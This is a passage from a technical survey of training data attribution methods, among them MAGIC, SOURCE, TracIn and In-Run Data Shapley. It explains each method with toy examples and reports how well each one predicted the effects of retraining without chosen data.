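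| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001, 0.00005, 0.00001 | 0.73, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006, 0.000002, 0.0000005 | 0.28, 0.34, 0.67 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.33 |

The correction improves the correlation in every row and nearly doubles it for GPT-2. This also raises some doubt about the three periods, because they come from applying an SGD formula to an AdamW run. However, averages over batches may be more reliable than rankings of single examples.

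Matching the formula to the optimiser isn't enough at higher learning rates. For the fully connected network at 0.001, an ordinary learning rate for AdamW, the corrected formula reaches only 0.21. The best results for the digit classifiers come from runs in which the network hardly changed. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most per step, so fewer than 100 steps at 0.00001 change it by less than about 0.001 in total. None of the runs in the table lasts 100 steps, and the Llama run ends before its learning rate has finished warming up. These runs therefore provide little evidence about skipping an example early in a pretraining run, with tens of thousands of steps still to come.

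The number of remaining steps matters because the error builds up. At each step, the difference between the two runs is approximated as a small linear change, and the part this leaves out carries over into the next step. A higher learning rate makes each error larger. When Deng and colleagues compared examples within a single batch, the corrected ranking was close to perfect for batches near the end of training at all three learning rates they tried, and worse for earlier batches. In the fully connected network, nearly all of the error left after the AdamW correction was in the predicted parameter change. In the toy run, by contrast, the predicted parameter change was exact and the whole error came from the query's loss.

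They also derived a warning signal for individual scores, which estimates the ignored part of each step from quantities in the recorded run. In tests on the digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the actual error size was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could use it to find the least reliable scores without retraining.

Because error builds up, looking less far ahead can work better. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues chose training examples by their predicted effect K steps later instead of at the end. For the fully connected network, the best of the four values of K they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effects, but beyond some point the formula predicts them too poorly to be useful.

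### Influence that changes during training

Even in the toy run, the effect of skipping an example on the loss can change sign as training continues. Suppose we skip A and measure the loss on a query of value 1. After the first step, the parameter is 2 with A and 0 without it. Both are equally far from 1, so both models have a loss of 0.5. After the step on B, the loss is 0.5 higher without A, so A has helped. After the step on C, it is 0.125 lower without A, so A has done harm. The difference between the two parameters shrinks at both of these steps, but the sign changes because the step on C moves the model without A to the query and the model with A away from it.

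Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found sign changes caused by the order in which a network learns distinctions. They trained a small linear network to list the features of animals and plants. Such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, first separating animals from plants and then mammals from birds. Lee and colleagues retrained it without "dog" and compared the loss on other items throughout training. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, having "dog" in the data helped it learn "sparrow". Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made its predictions for "sparrow" worse. The effect on an item peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction.

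Their explanation treats learning as a shift of probability between two kinds of solution. They measure influence by how strongly the losses on two examples vary together across nearby models. If a fraction p of the probability is on the new solution, the shift adds p(1 − p) times the product of the two changes in loss to this measure. When both losses fall by 1, the added term rises from 0.09 at p = 0.1 to a peak of 0.25 at p = 0.5, then falls. When one loss falls and the other rises, the term is negative. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, not SGD, so the retraining results are stronger evidence.

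Because that retraining left "dog" out of the whole run, it doesn't show when "dog" had to be present. Lee and colleagues therefore also removed single items for short periods. The loss changed most when the period coincided with the peak in estimated influence. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) describes a similar test on ordinary classifiers. Each of 256 examples was left out for one epoch at a time, and the change in loss was recorded after that epoch. The changes generally became smaller as the model converged, but some examples gained influence over training, some kept a steady influence and others fluctuated widely. These are immediate effects, which later epochs could erase or reverse.

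Lee and colleagues report sudden changes in language models too. These occur for tokens with a structural role, such as delimiters, and their timing matches known transitions in what the models learn. This evidence comes from estimated influence.

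## Differentiating through the whole training run

The single-step formula estimates the effect of using an example once, but training may use the same example many times. *MAGIC* accounts for all these uses by giving each example a single weight for the whole run, where 1 keeps the example and 0 removes it. It takes the derivative of the final query loss with respect to that weight at 1 and extrapolates linearly to 0. This estimates the effect of removing the example while keeping the initialisation and order unchanged.

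*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term metagradient for the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to any choice made before training, such as the learning rate or the weight given to each training example. Computing it requires unrolled differentiation.

### One backward pass for all the examples

Like the method of Hara and colleagues, the program works backwards from the query's gradient, so one pass per query covers every example. At each step, it records how that step's weights affect the final measurement.

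Let xₜ be everything that training passes on to step t, which means the parameters and the optimiser's state. One step is then xₜ₊₁ = hₜ(xₜ, w), where w is the list of weights. If Δₜ is the derivative of the final measurement with respect to xₜ, the chain rule gives

Δₜ = (∂hₜ/∂xₜ)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁

contribution of step t = (∂hₜ/∂w)ᵀ Δₜ₊₁

Summing the contributions over all steps gives the derivative with respect to every weight. Because xₜ includes AdamW's running averages, the calculation needs no separate correction for AdamW.

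The table shows the backward pass for the toy run when it goes through A, B, C twice and ends at 1.6875. The measurement is the final parameter. An example's contribution at each step is the move it caused at that step, multiplied by the sensitivity of the final parameter to a change at that point.

| Step | Example | Move | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | C | 0.3125 | 1 | 0.3125 |
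| 5 | B | −1.375 | 0.5 | −0.6875 |
| 4 | A | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | C | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | B | −1 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

A's two contributions add up to 0.375, which is the sum of the effects of skipping each use separately. Skipping both uses has a larger effect, 0.4375, because without the first use the second would have moved the parameter further.

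### Recomputing the states instead of storing them

The backward pass needs the training state at every step, in reverse order. Standard automatic differentiation software would store the result of every elementary operation in training. Engstrom and colleagues note that this takes terabytes even for a toy digit classifier. Storing only the state between steps takes less space, but the total still grows with the length of the run.

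The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the others. This works only if training is deterministic, so that rerunning from a saved state reproduces the original run. In a run of 1,000 steps, for example, the program first saves every hundredth state. It then goes back to step 900 and replays the last hundred steps, saving every tenth state, and replays the last ten steps, saving every state. After differentiating through those ten steps, it deletes their states and moves on to the ten steps before them. It never holds more than about 30 states at once.

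In general, if the program splits each stretch into k parts, storage grows in proportion to k log_k(T) for a run of T steps, and the program runs training 1 + log_k(T) times, which is four times in the example. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for data attribution, adds a second scheme that uses more disk space but less computation. Its storage grows with the square root of T, and its computation grows only in proportion to T.

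An older approach runs the optimiser in reverse from the final model, so it needs no saved states. Engstrom and colleagues reject it because even plain SGD is not reversible, and reversing the optimisers that are reversible causes numerical precision problems.

### Smooth training

REPLAY computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding, but the derivative may be useless. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values for standard training procedures. The trained model can respond erratically to small changes in the training set-up, so the derivative at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby.

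They test whether training is smooth by training three models: one with the original set-up, one with a small random change to it, and one with twice that change. If training is smooth, the second half of the change should push each parameter in the same direction as the first half did. Their score averages this agreement over the parameters, giving more weight to those that moved further, and runs from −1 to 1. For a small image classifier, the score improved with wider layers, normalising values before each activation function instead of after it, and scaling down the network's output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, though the most accurate versions weren't always smooth.

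Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, describe a source of roughness in AdamW's division by √v, where v is the running average of a parameter's squared gradients. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which is 500,000 at v = 10⁻¹². Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ under the root keeps the slope below 500, but it also changes how the model trains, so a developer can't simply make the constant as large as the differentiation requires.

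Another workaround, from *MAGIC*, is to train the model for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the later steps. This often makes training smooth enough, but the method then can't estimate how the data in those first steps affected the model, which matters if early examples have large effects.

### MAGIC's predictions and their cost

MAGIC, the attribution method of Ilyas and Engstrom, uses REPLAY to differentiate the query loss with respect to the data weights. They call the result the exact influence function. Unlike the influence-function formula described earlier, it follows the recorded run and doesn't depend on the curvature at the final model.

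The MAGIC paper tested the method by dropping random subsets of the training data and retraining with every random choice fixed. When 1% of the data was dropped, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It was 0.97 for instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the other methods' scores had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot.

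These results are strong evidence that the derivative can predict reruns of one particular model. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because they aim to predict the average over seeds. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the subsets grew from 1% to 20% of the data, as expected of a straight-line estimate.

MAGIC runs a separate backward pass for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For ResNet-9, one pass took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while the older methods took 20 to 100 times longer for a single query. But their running time hardly rises with more queries, so MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Attributing 1,000 queries separately would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. If the experimenter only needs the average loss over those 1,000 inputs, one pass is enough,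 because the average is a single number.

### Sharing passes between queries

In the toy run, one backward pass is enough for every query. The model has a single parameter, so the derivatives of any query's loss are the values in the table (0.375 for A, −0.75 for B, 0.375 for C) multiplied by the slope of that loss at 1.6875. A network has millions of parameters, and different queries depend on different combinations of them, so each query generally needs its own backward pass.

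A backward pass can still measure several queries together. If it starts from a weighted sum of their gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their scores. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) make a limited number of these passes and approximate each query's scores with the closest combination of the results. Finding that combination takes an additional forward pass through training for each backward pass.

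They tested this with 500 queries on ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-parameter language model they fine-tuned on short stories. The table gives the LDS with 1% of the data removed, for the version designed to maximise LDS.

| Backward passes | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the passes, the method scores less than half as high as MAGIC. It still beats the simplest alternative, measuring 50 of the queries directly and approximating the others from those, which scored 0.22 and 0.27.

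Part of the difficulty is that some queries are far more sensitive to the training data than others. Among 1,000 test photographs, the sizes of the full score lists differed by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the largest quarter accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size. A second version of the method, which minimises the total error, reduced the overall relative error to 0.45% with 500 passes, but the average error per query was still 45%. The overall figure alone would therefore mislead readers into trusting the scores for hundreds of queries on which the method provided very little information.

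### SOURCE and a few checkpoints

Bae, Lin and colleagues avoid most of the computation by approximating the training run instead of following its exact path. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature keep the same average values within each segment. It can then replace thousands of steps with one formula per segment. Their experiments used six checkpoints.

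Suppose a segment has K steps, an average learning rate η and an average Hessian H, and let g be the example's average gradient there. If an earlier removal has already displaced the parameters, the segment multiplies that displacement by approximately

S = exp(−ηKH)

Leaving the example out during the segment adds a new displacement of

r = (1/N)(I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

where N is the number of training examples. The exponential stands for K successive multiplications by I − ηH, the matrix in the single-step formula. To estimate the effect on the final model, SOURCE multiplies each segment's r by the S of every later segment and adds up the results.

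The table shows the results for η = 0.1 and K = 100, with the factor 1/N left out and a gradient of 1 in each direction.

| Curvature | Displacement added by the segment | Undamped influence function | Fraction of an earlier displacement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 0.90 |

In the steep direction, SOURCE agrees with the influence function because 100 steps are enough to reach the minimum. In the flattest direction, the influence function gives a displacement ten times larger than SOURCE does, because it gives the full distance to a minimum that training had no time to reach, while SOURCE accounts for the model not having converged. With a single segment, SOURCE is nearly the same as an influence function with damping 1/(ηK), so the length of training determines the damping, which users otherwise choose by hand.

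For an example used only in the first of two stages, the estimate is S₂r₁, where the subscripts refer to the stages. The method calculates the displacement at the end of the first stage, then shrinks it in the directions that the second stage's data constrain. In the earlier toy example with fine-tuning, removing A from pretraining lowered the parameter by 0.5, and the two fine-tuning steps reduced that change to 0.125. The exact factor is therefore 0.25, while SOURCE's exponential would give 0.37 because it is accurate only for small steps. An influence function computed on the combined data cannot separate the stages. It assumes that the final model is optimal for both datasets, even though fine-tuning often makes a model worse on its pretraining data.

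SOURCE averages over the positions within a segment where training could have used an example, so it does not require the actual position. Its estimate is therefore the same for an early use and a late one unless they fall in different segments. Because it uses a form of the Gauss–Newton matrix, a displacement in its formula can shrink or persist but never grow.

Bae, Lin and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. They found its advantage clearest for models that had not converged and for models trained in several stages. Their largest model was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters.

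Quirke and colleagues later ran four methods on the same task, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They compared predictions for 50 queries with the results of 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983 and SOURCE had 0.387. An influence function with a compact approximation of the curvature scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which also compresses the gradients, scored 0.184. The MAGIC score is useful confirmation because it comes from a different group with its own code. SOURCE's lower score suggests that about six checkpoints are a poor substitute for every step when predicting the outcome of one run, though SOURCE may still predict averages well.

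### A whole pretraining run

The language models in these tests started from pretrained parameters. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used the *Bergson* version of MAGIC on models trained from scratch, to see how they learn arithmetic. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats, which they call families:

- worked examples, in the same layout as the test;
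- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176;
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in sentences;
- code traces, which give the steps as lines of a program.

The test had 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying. The models' training data included both operations, and two-step problems in other orders, but no problems in that order. A model with 86 million parameters, trained for 30,518 steps on a billion tokens, solved 189 of the problems.

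Differentiating through that whole run failed. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards, and 44.7% of the scores for blocks of text overflowed, so they were no longer finite numbers.

Such slow growth is enough because it compounds. The usual 32-bit format holds numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 0.4% a step exceeds this after

ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.004) ≈ 22,200 steps

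and at 0.5% a step it does so after about 17,800. Over all 30,518 steps it would grow by a factor of between 10⁵³ and 10⁶⁶. Because the backward pass begins at the end of training, the overflow should affect the blocks used earliest, in the first 27% to 42% of the run. The observed share is slightly higher, which could happen if the derivative started above 1 or if an intermediate product overflowed before the derivative itself.

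A 64-bit format could store these numbers, since it goes up to about 10³⁰⁸, but they would still be useless for predicting the effect of removing a block. A derivative of 10⁵⁰ can be correct for an extremely small change in a block's weight, but removing the block is a much larger change. In one of the later tests on a larger model, removing a random 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by about 0.0003.

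Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues then capped the size of the derivative during the backward pass, without changing the training run. All the scores became finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. Each figure is based on 12 retrained subsets, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. That range excludes the near-perfect predictions seen in shorter runs, but not a moderate correlation. Capping also shrinks the scores of earlier blocks relative to later ones, and the scores are no longer the derivative of the run.

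Increasing AdamW's constant didn't solve the problem either. Without the constant, scores were not finite even over short stretches. At 10⁻⁶ they were accurate over short stretches, and at 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned any arithmetic.

### Short windows

Differentiating through only 100 steps of training, starting from a saved checkpoint, gave much better results. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did this from four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, using 512 blocks per step. At those checkpoints the model could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems. For each 100-step window they retrained 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the window's blocks each time. The median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the one that began when the model could solve 17 problems.

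Following the training run matters even over 100 steps. Multiplying each block's gradient by the query's gradient at the start of the window, which needs no unrolling, gave an LDS of 0.21 and 0.13 on two training windows at 152 million parameters.

The method soon stopped working as the window got longer. For the 86-million-parameter model with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Results were also worse with smaller batches, but those tests usually had more steps too, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

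The collapse at 400 steps more likely comes from the gradual build-up of error that Deng and colleagues found in single-step estimates. Overflow has little to do with it, because growth of 0.45% a step multiplies the derivative by only about six over that distance.

### Blocks and families

A block's score applies to one training run, and in these experiments it was almost no help in predicting which blocks would be helpful in another. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimiser or AdamW's constant, the rank correlation between the scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the seed gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08.

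Results were more consistent for the families. The table shows how often each family appeared among the 5% most helpful and 5% most harmful blocks, relative to its share of the data, in the window when the skill was first appearing. Chance would give a value of 1. The last column comes from a separate experiment that removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks from one family and trained on the rest for eight epochs. Its results are averaged over three seeds.

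| Family | Among most helpful | Among most harmful | Problems solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts are common among both the highest and the lowest scores. Some blocks from these families raise the loss a lot and others lower it a lot, so the average score for each family is close to zero. A high value in the table therefore means that the loss is sensitive to a family's blocks, and doesn't mean that the family helps overall. Similar patterns appeared with other seeds and training settings.

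The four arithmetic families come in the same order in the removal experiment, but two unrelated rankings of four items would agree perfectly one time in 24. The result for worked examples is also less surprising because no other family uses the test's layout, so without them the model may have failed on the format as much as on the arithmetic. Removing web text raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data, which would explain the gain.

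### Why some runs can be differentiated

The number of steps can't be the only difference between the runs where MAGIC succeeded and the pretraining run where it failed. The table compares runs of known length. All were tested by removing 1% of the data, except the complete run, for which the fraction removed is not stated.

| Run | Starting point | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92M language model, short stories | Pretrained | 256 | 0.995 |
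| ResNet-9, photographs | Random parameters | 2,000 | 0.91 |
| 152M language model, windows | Checkpoint | 100 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86M language model, longest window | Checkpoint | 400 | −0.08 |
| 86M language model, complete run with capping | Random parameters | 30,518 | 0.17 and 0.22 |

Starting from random parameters does not by itself make differentiating through training fail. It worked for ResNet-9, which trained from random parameters for five times as many steps as the window that failed. ResNet-9 was trained with large batches, and its design includes wide layers and normalisation before each activation, both of which Engstrom and colleagues had found to make training smoother.

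Among the language models, how far the parameters move may matter more than the number of steps. In each step, AdamW moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. Chen and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.000005 in the short-story run, so 256 steps could move a parameter by at most about 0.0013. The arithmetic windows used a rate of 0.0002, which allows 0.02 over 100 steps and 0.08 over 400. By this measure, the fine-tuned model stayed much closer to its starting point than even the successful windows did, so a straight-line estimate had less distance over which to become inaccurate. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that single-step estimates get worse at higher learning rates. But these are separate studies, and their models also differed in data, batch sizes and queries.

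The largest application so far also involved fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, or about 1,000 steps if training used each token once, and changed only a small set of added parameters. They used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved the model's score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. MAGIC evidently found tokens that mattered, but beating random removal is much easier than predicting the effect of removing a particular subset.

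Nobody has yet shown accurate predictions from differentiating through all of a language model's pretraining. The evidence that it fails comes from one group, one kind of data and models that are very small by current standards, and Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues leave open whether another optimiser or backward pass could work. For now, getting reliable scores from pretraining requires choosing a short window and checking it by retraining. The scores predict how the model at the end of that window would differ without a block. In the 152-million-parameter run, training continued for about 87,000 steps after the checkpoint where the last window began, and the scores don't estimate how much of any block's effect would have remained after those steps.

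## TracIn and crediting examples with loss changes during training

The methods in the last two sections have to work out how later training steps changed an example's effect, and much of their error builds up in doing so. TracIn ignores those later steps and credits an example with the fall in the query's loss at each step that uses it. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* as a simpler alternative to influence functions.

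### From loss changes to dot products

In its ideal form, TracIn assumes that every batch contains a single example. The credit of example z for query q is then

ideal credit = Σ [L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁)], summed over the steps t that use z

A positive credit means training on the example lowered the query's loss. Each change in loss is credited to exactly one example, so the credits add up to the total fall in loss over the run.

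In the toy run A, B, C with a query of value 2, the parameter goes 0 → 2 → 1 → 1.5 and the query's loss goes 2 → 0 → 0.5 → 0.125. The credits are 2 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.375 for C, which add up to 1.875, the total drop in loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares TracIn to Integrated Gradients, which explains a network's output by adding up gradients along a path between two inputs. TracIn does the same along the path the parameters took during training.

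Computing ideal credits requires measuring the query's loss at every step, so someone has to choose the query before training starts. Garima and colleagues therefore make three approximations.

They begin by replacing the actual change in loss with a straight-line estimate, which turns the credit into a dot product of two gradients:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the example's loss also lowers the query's. It leaves out the curvature of the query's loss. This hardly mattered for a small digit classifier, where the correlation between estimated and actual loss changes at single steps was 0.978. It matters a great deal in the toy run, where the steps are large. B's step raises the query's loss by 0.5, but B gets a score of 0 because the parameter is at the query when the step begins, and the query's gradient there is zero.

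Batches with several examples need a further approximation, because the loss changes only once per batch. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that crediting the whole batch with the change doesn't separate the examples that helped from those that did harm. The straight-line estimate is a sum over the batch, so each example can have its own term, divided by the batch size. This treats the examples as if they had acted independently.

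The last approximation avoids going back to every step. TracInCP, the checkpoint version, adds up the dot products at a few saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ), summed over the checkpoints i

It scores every example at every checkpoint, as though training used each example once between one checkpoint and the next, so an example's actual position in the order no longer matters. The table shows each version's results in the toy run, with the final model as the only checkpoint.

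| Example | Actual fall in loss at its step | Dot product at its step | Dot product at the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.625 |
| B = 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| C = 2 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Total | 1.875 | 4.5 | 0.375 |

A new example D = 2 would get the same checkpoint score as C, even though training never used it. Garima and colleagues accept this and suggest reading the score as the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. They call this an improvement in one sense, because another run would use the data in a different order. But TracInCP then no longer describes what happened in the recorded run.

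The choice of checkpoints also affects the scores. When Garima and colleagues looked for mislabelled photographs, scores from the 30th checkpoint flagged more deer and frogs and scores from the 150th flagged more trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Checkpoints from the end of training add little, since the gradients are small by then. For the digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did.

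The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs a wrong label and ranked all the photographs by self-influence, the score of an example with itself as the query. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. This result is useful, but it is weak evidence that TracIn can predict the effect of removing an example. Self-influence is the squared length of the example's own gradient, added up over checkpoints, and mislabelled photographs have long gradients because the network's predictions keep differing from their labels. A method could do well on this test and still predict poorly how one example affects another.

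### Why removing A costs less than its credit

Skipping A in the toy run raises the final loss from 0.125 to 0.5. This rise of 0.375 is less than a fifth of A's credit of 2. The next table shows why by listing the credits in the runs with and without A.

| Step | Credit with A in the run | Credit without A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | |
| B | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Total fall in loss | 1.875 | 1.5 |

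With A in the run, B's step pulls the parameter away from the query and undoes part of A's improvement. Without A, the parameter is already at 0 before B's step, so that step does no harm. C's step then moves the parameter from 0 to 1, which provides much of the improvement A would have made. Removing A therefore gives up a loss reduction of 2 but recovers 0.5 at B's step and 1.125 at C's, so the query's final loss is 0.375 higher.

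An example's credit and the effect of removing it can have opposite signs. For a query of value 1.2, A's step lowers the loss by 0.4, the largest credit of the three. Yet the final loss is 0.045 with A and 0.02 without it, so skipping A would have improved the finished model on this query.

C's credit, by contrast, exactly equals the effect of removing C, because no step follows it. With one example per batch, the ideal credit at any step is the effect of skipping that step if training stopped right after it.

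### Leaving out the later steps

The unrolled formula for skipping an example at step t has a product of matrices in the middle, which describes how later steps shrink or amplify the initial change. Replacing this product with the identity matrix, as if later steps preserved every change in full, leaves

ηₜ ∇L(q, θ_T) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

This is nearly TracIn, except that TracIn also takes the query's gradient at step t, whereas here it comes from the final model. In the toy run, removing the product changes the predicted effect of skipping A from 0.25 to 1 and that of skipping B from −0.25 to −0.5. The predicted effect of skipping C stays at 0.25.

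Dropping the product does little harm if later steps barely change the displacement. Along a direction with curvature h, K later steps at learning rate η leave a fraction (1 − ηh)ᴷ of the displacement, which stays above 0.9 if ηhK is below about 0.1. That allows about ten later steps when ηh is 0.01 and about a thousand when ηh is 0.0001. TracIn also requires the query's gradient to stay about the same from step t to the end. Both conditions are plausible near the end of a run, during light fine-tuning, and for queries that depend mainly on flat directions of the loss. They are much less plausible for an example from early pretraining.

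If the only aim is to rank examples, shrinking all their effects by the same factor would do no harm. In the toy run, two examples from the same batch would keep their ranking, because the later steps multiply both effects by the same number. In a network, the later steps shrink effects in some directions much more than in others, so even examples from the same batch can swap ranks.

### In-Run Data Shapley

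When TracIn credits examples in the same batch, the credits can add up to more than the actual drop in loss. Suppose A and C share the first batch of the toy run, and their average gradient moves the parameter from 0 to 1.5. The loss on the query of value 2 falls by 1.875, but the dot products give A a credit of 2 and C a credit of 1, for a total of 3. The total is too high because the dot products use the loss's initial rate of decrease for the whole step. The loss falls more slowly as the parameter nears the query, so each example's move reduces both its own effect and the other's.

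*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss change at each step using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Each training example's share is the amount by which it lowers the loss when added, averaged over all the orders in which the training examples could be added. In the example, still dividing the gradients by 2, A alone would lower the loss by 1.5, C alone by 0.875, and both together by 1.875. A contributes 1.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 1.25. C's share is 0.625, and the two shares add up to 1.875.

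The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a total gain that satisfies four properties: participants that never change the total get nothing, interchangeable participants get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and a participant's share of a sum of gains is the sum of its shares of each gain. Wang, Mittal and colleagues use the last property to compute each training example's share one step at a time and add the shares over the whole run. They call the result In-Run Data Shapley.

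Trying every order is impossible for a realistic batch, so they approximate the loss change with a Taylor expansion, for which the Shapley value has a simple formula. The first-order version is the same dot product as TracIn's before the checkpoint approximation. With the learning rate η already divided by the batch size, the second-order version is

credit at step t = η g_q · g_z − (η²/2) g_zᵀ H_q Σ g_j

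where g_q and g_z are the gradients of the query and the example, H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss, and the sum covers every example in the batch. The second term usually lowers the credit of examples that push the parameters in the same direction as the rest of the batch. In the toy batch it lowers A's credit by 0.75 and C's by 0.375, which gives the exact shares because the toy loss is quadratic. The correction only applies within a batch, so copies of an example that fall in different batches don't share credit in this way.

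The method also has to be fast enough to run during training. Computing a separate gradient for each example would lose the advantage of processing a batch together. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of a network's layers. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The dot product of two such gradients is the product of two short dot products:

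g₁ · g₂ = (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂)

where a is the input and b the output gradient. Ordinary training already computes these vectors. If the program adds the query to the batch, one backward pass yields every dot product without forming any example's full gradient. On one graphics processor, GPT-2 trained at 76.2 examples per second normally, 70.5 with first-order credits and 34.4 with second-order credits. Forming the gradients one by one reduced the speed to 4.2 and 1.8.

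The choice of a single run is deliberate. Data Shapley usually retrains the model on many subsets of the data and averages how much each example improves the result. Wang, Mittal and colleagues object that this evaluates a learning algorithm, not any particular model it produced. They add that the scores vary between retrainings, and that it is unclear whether each smaller subset should keep the original learning rate or have its own. These are good objections to averaging over retrained models, but they don't apply to every kind of retraining, because a replay with the seed and order fixed also describes one model.

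In-Run Data Shapley also doesn't estimate what training on a subset would have produced. Every step starts from the recorded parameters, which all the earlier data helped to shape. For the toy run without A, adding the credits of B and C gives −0.125, which would mean the loss rises from 2 to 2.125. Training on B and C actually lowers it to 0.5.

### What the credits found in pretraining text

Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about ten billion tokens from the Pile, with the Pile's validation text as the query. About 16% of the training text had negative second-order credit. When they removed this text and trained again, the new model needed around 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Removing text chosen by influence functions helped slightly less. The retraining shows that the negatively scored text slowed learning as a group, but it didn't test how well the credits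 predict the effect of removing any one text.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues also followed the credits over the first 10,000 steps, with a mathematical text as the query. Scientific papers had by far the largest share. General web pages helped during the first few steps, then their credit quickly became negative and finally settled near zero. The researchers attribute this to the order in which a model learns, since almost any text teaches a new model basic grammar. A single score from the final model would not show this change.

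Their third experiment concerned copyright. They had GPT-4 rewrite training texts to different degrees, used the rewrites as queries, and checked where each original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. One query turned a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting musicians into a story about a classical violinist discovering jazz. When a query shared only the topic of its original, the original ranked 142nd on average by second-order credit, 292nd by influence function and 20,917th by shared words. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that data owners deserve compensation even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks do show that a text can receive high credit for a query that shares little of its wording. However, about 140 other texts ranked higher on average, and a model trained without the original might have learned just as much from those.

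### Agreement with measured removals

TracIn-type scores have mostly done poorly in tests against real removals, though few of these tests used the original method. In the arithmetic experiments of Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, for example, the dot products that did poorly came from a single checkpoint. This is a harsh test of TracInCP, because adding more checkpoints might have helped.

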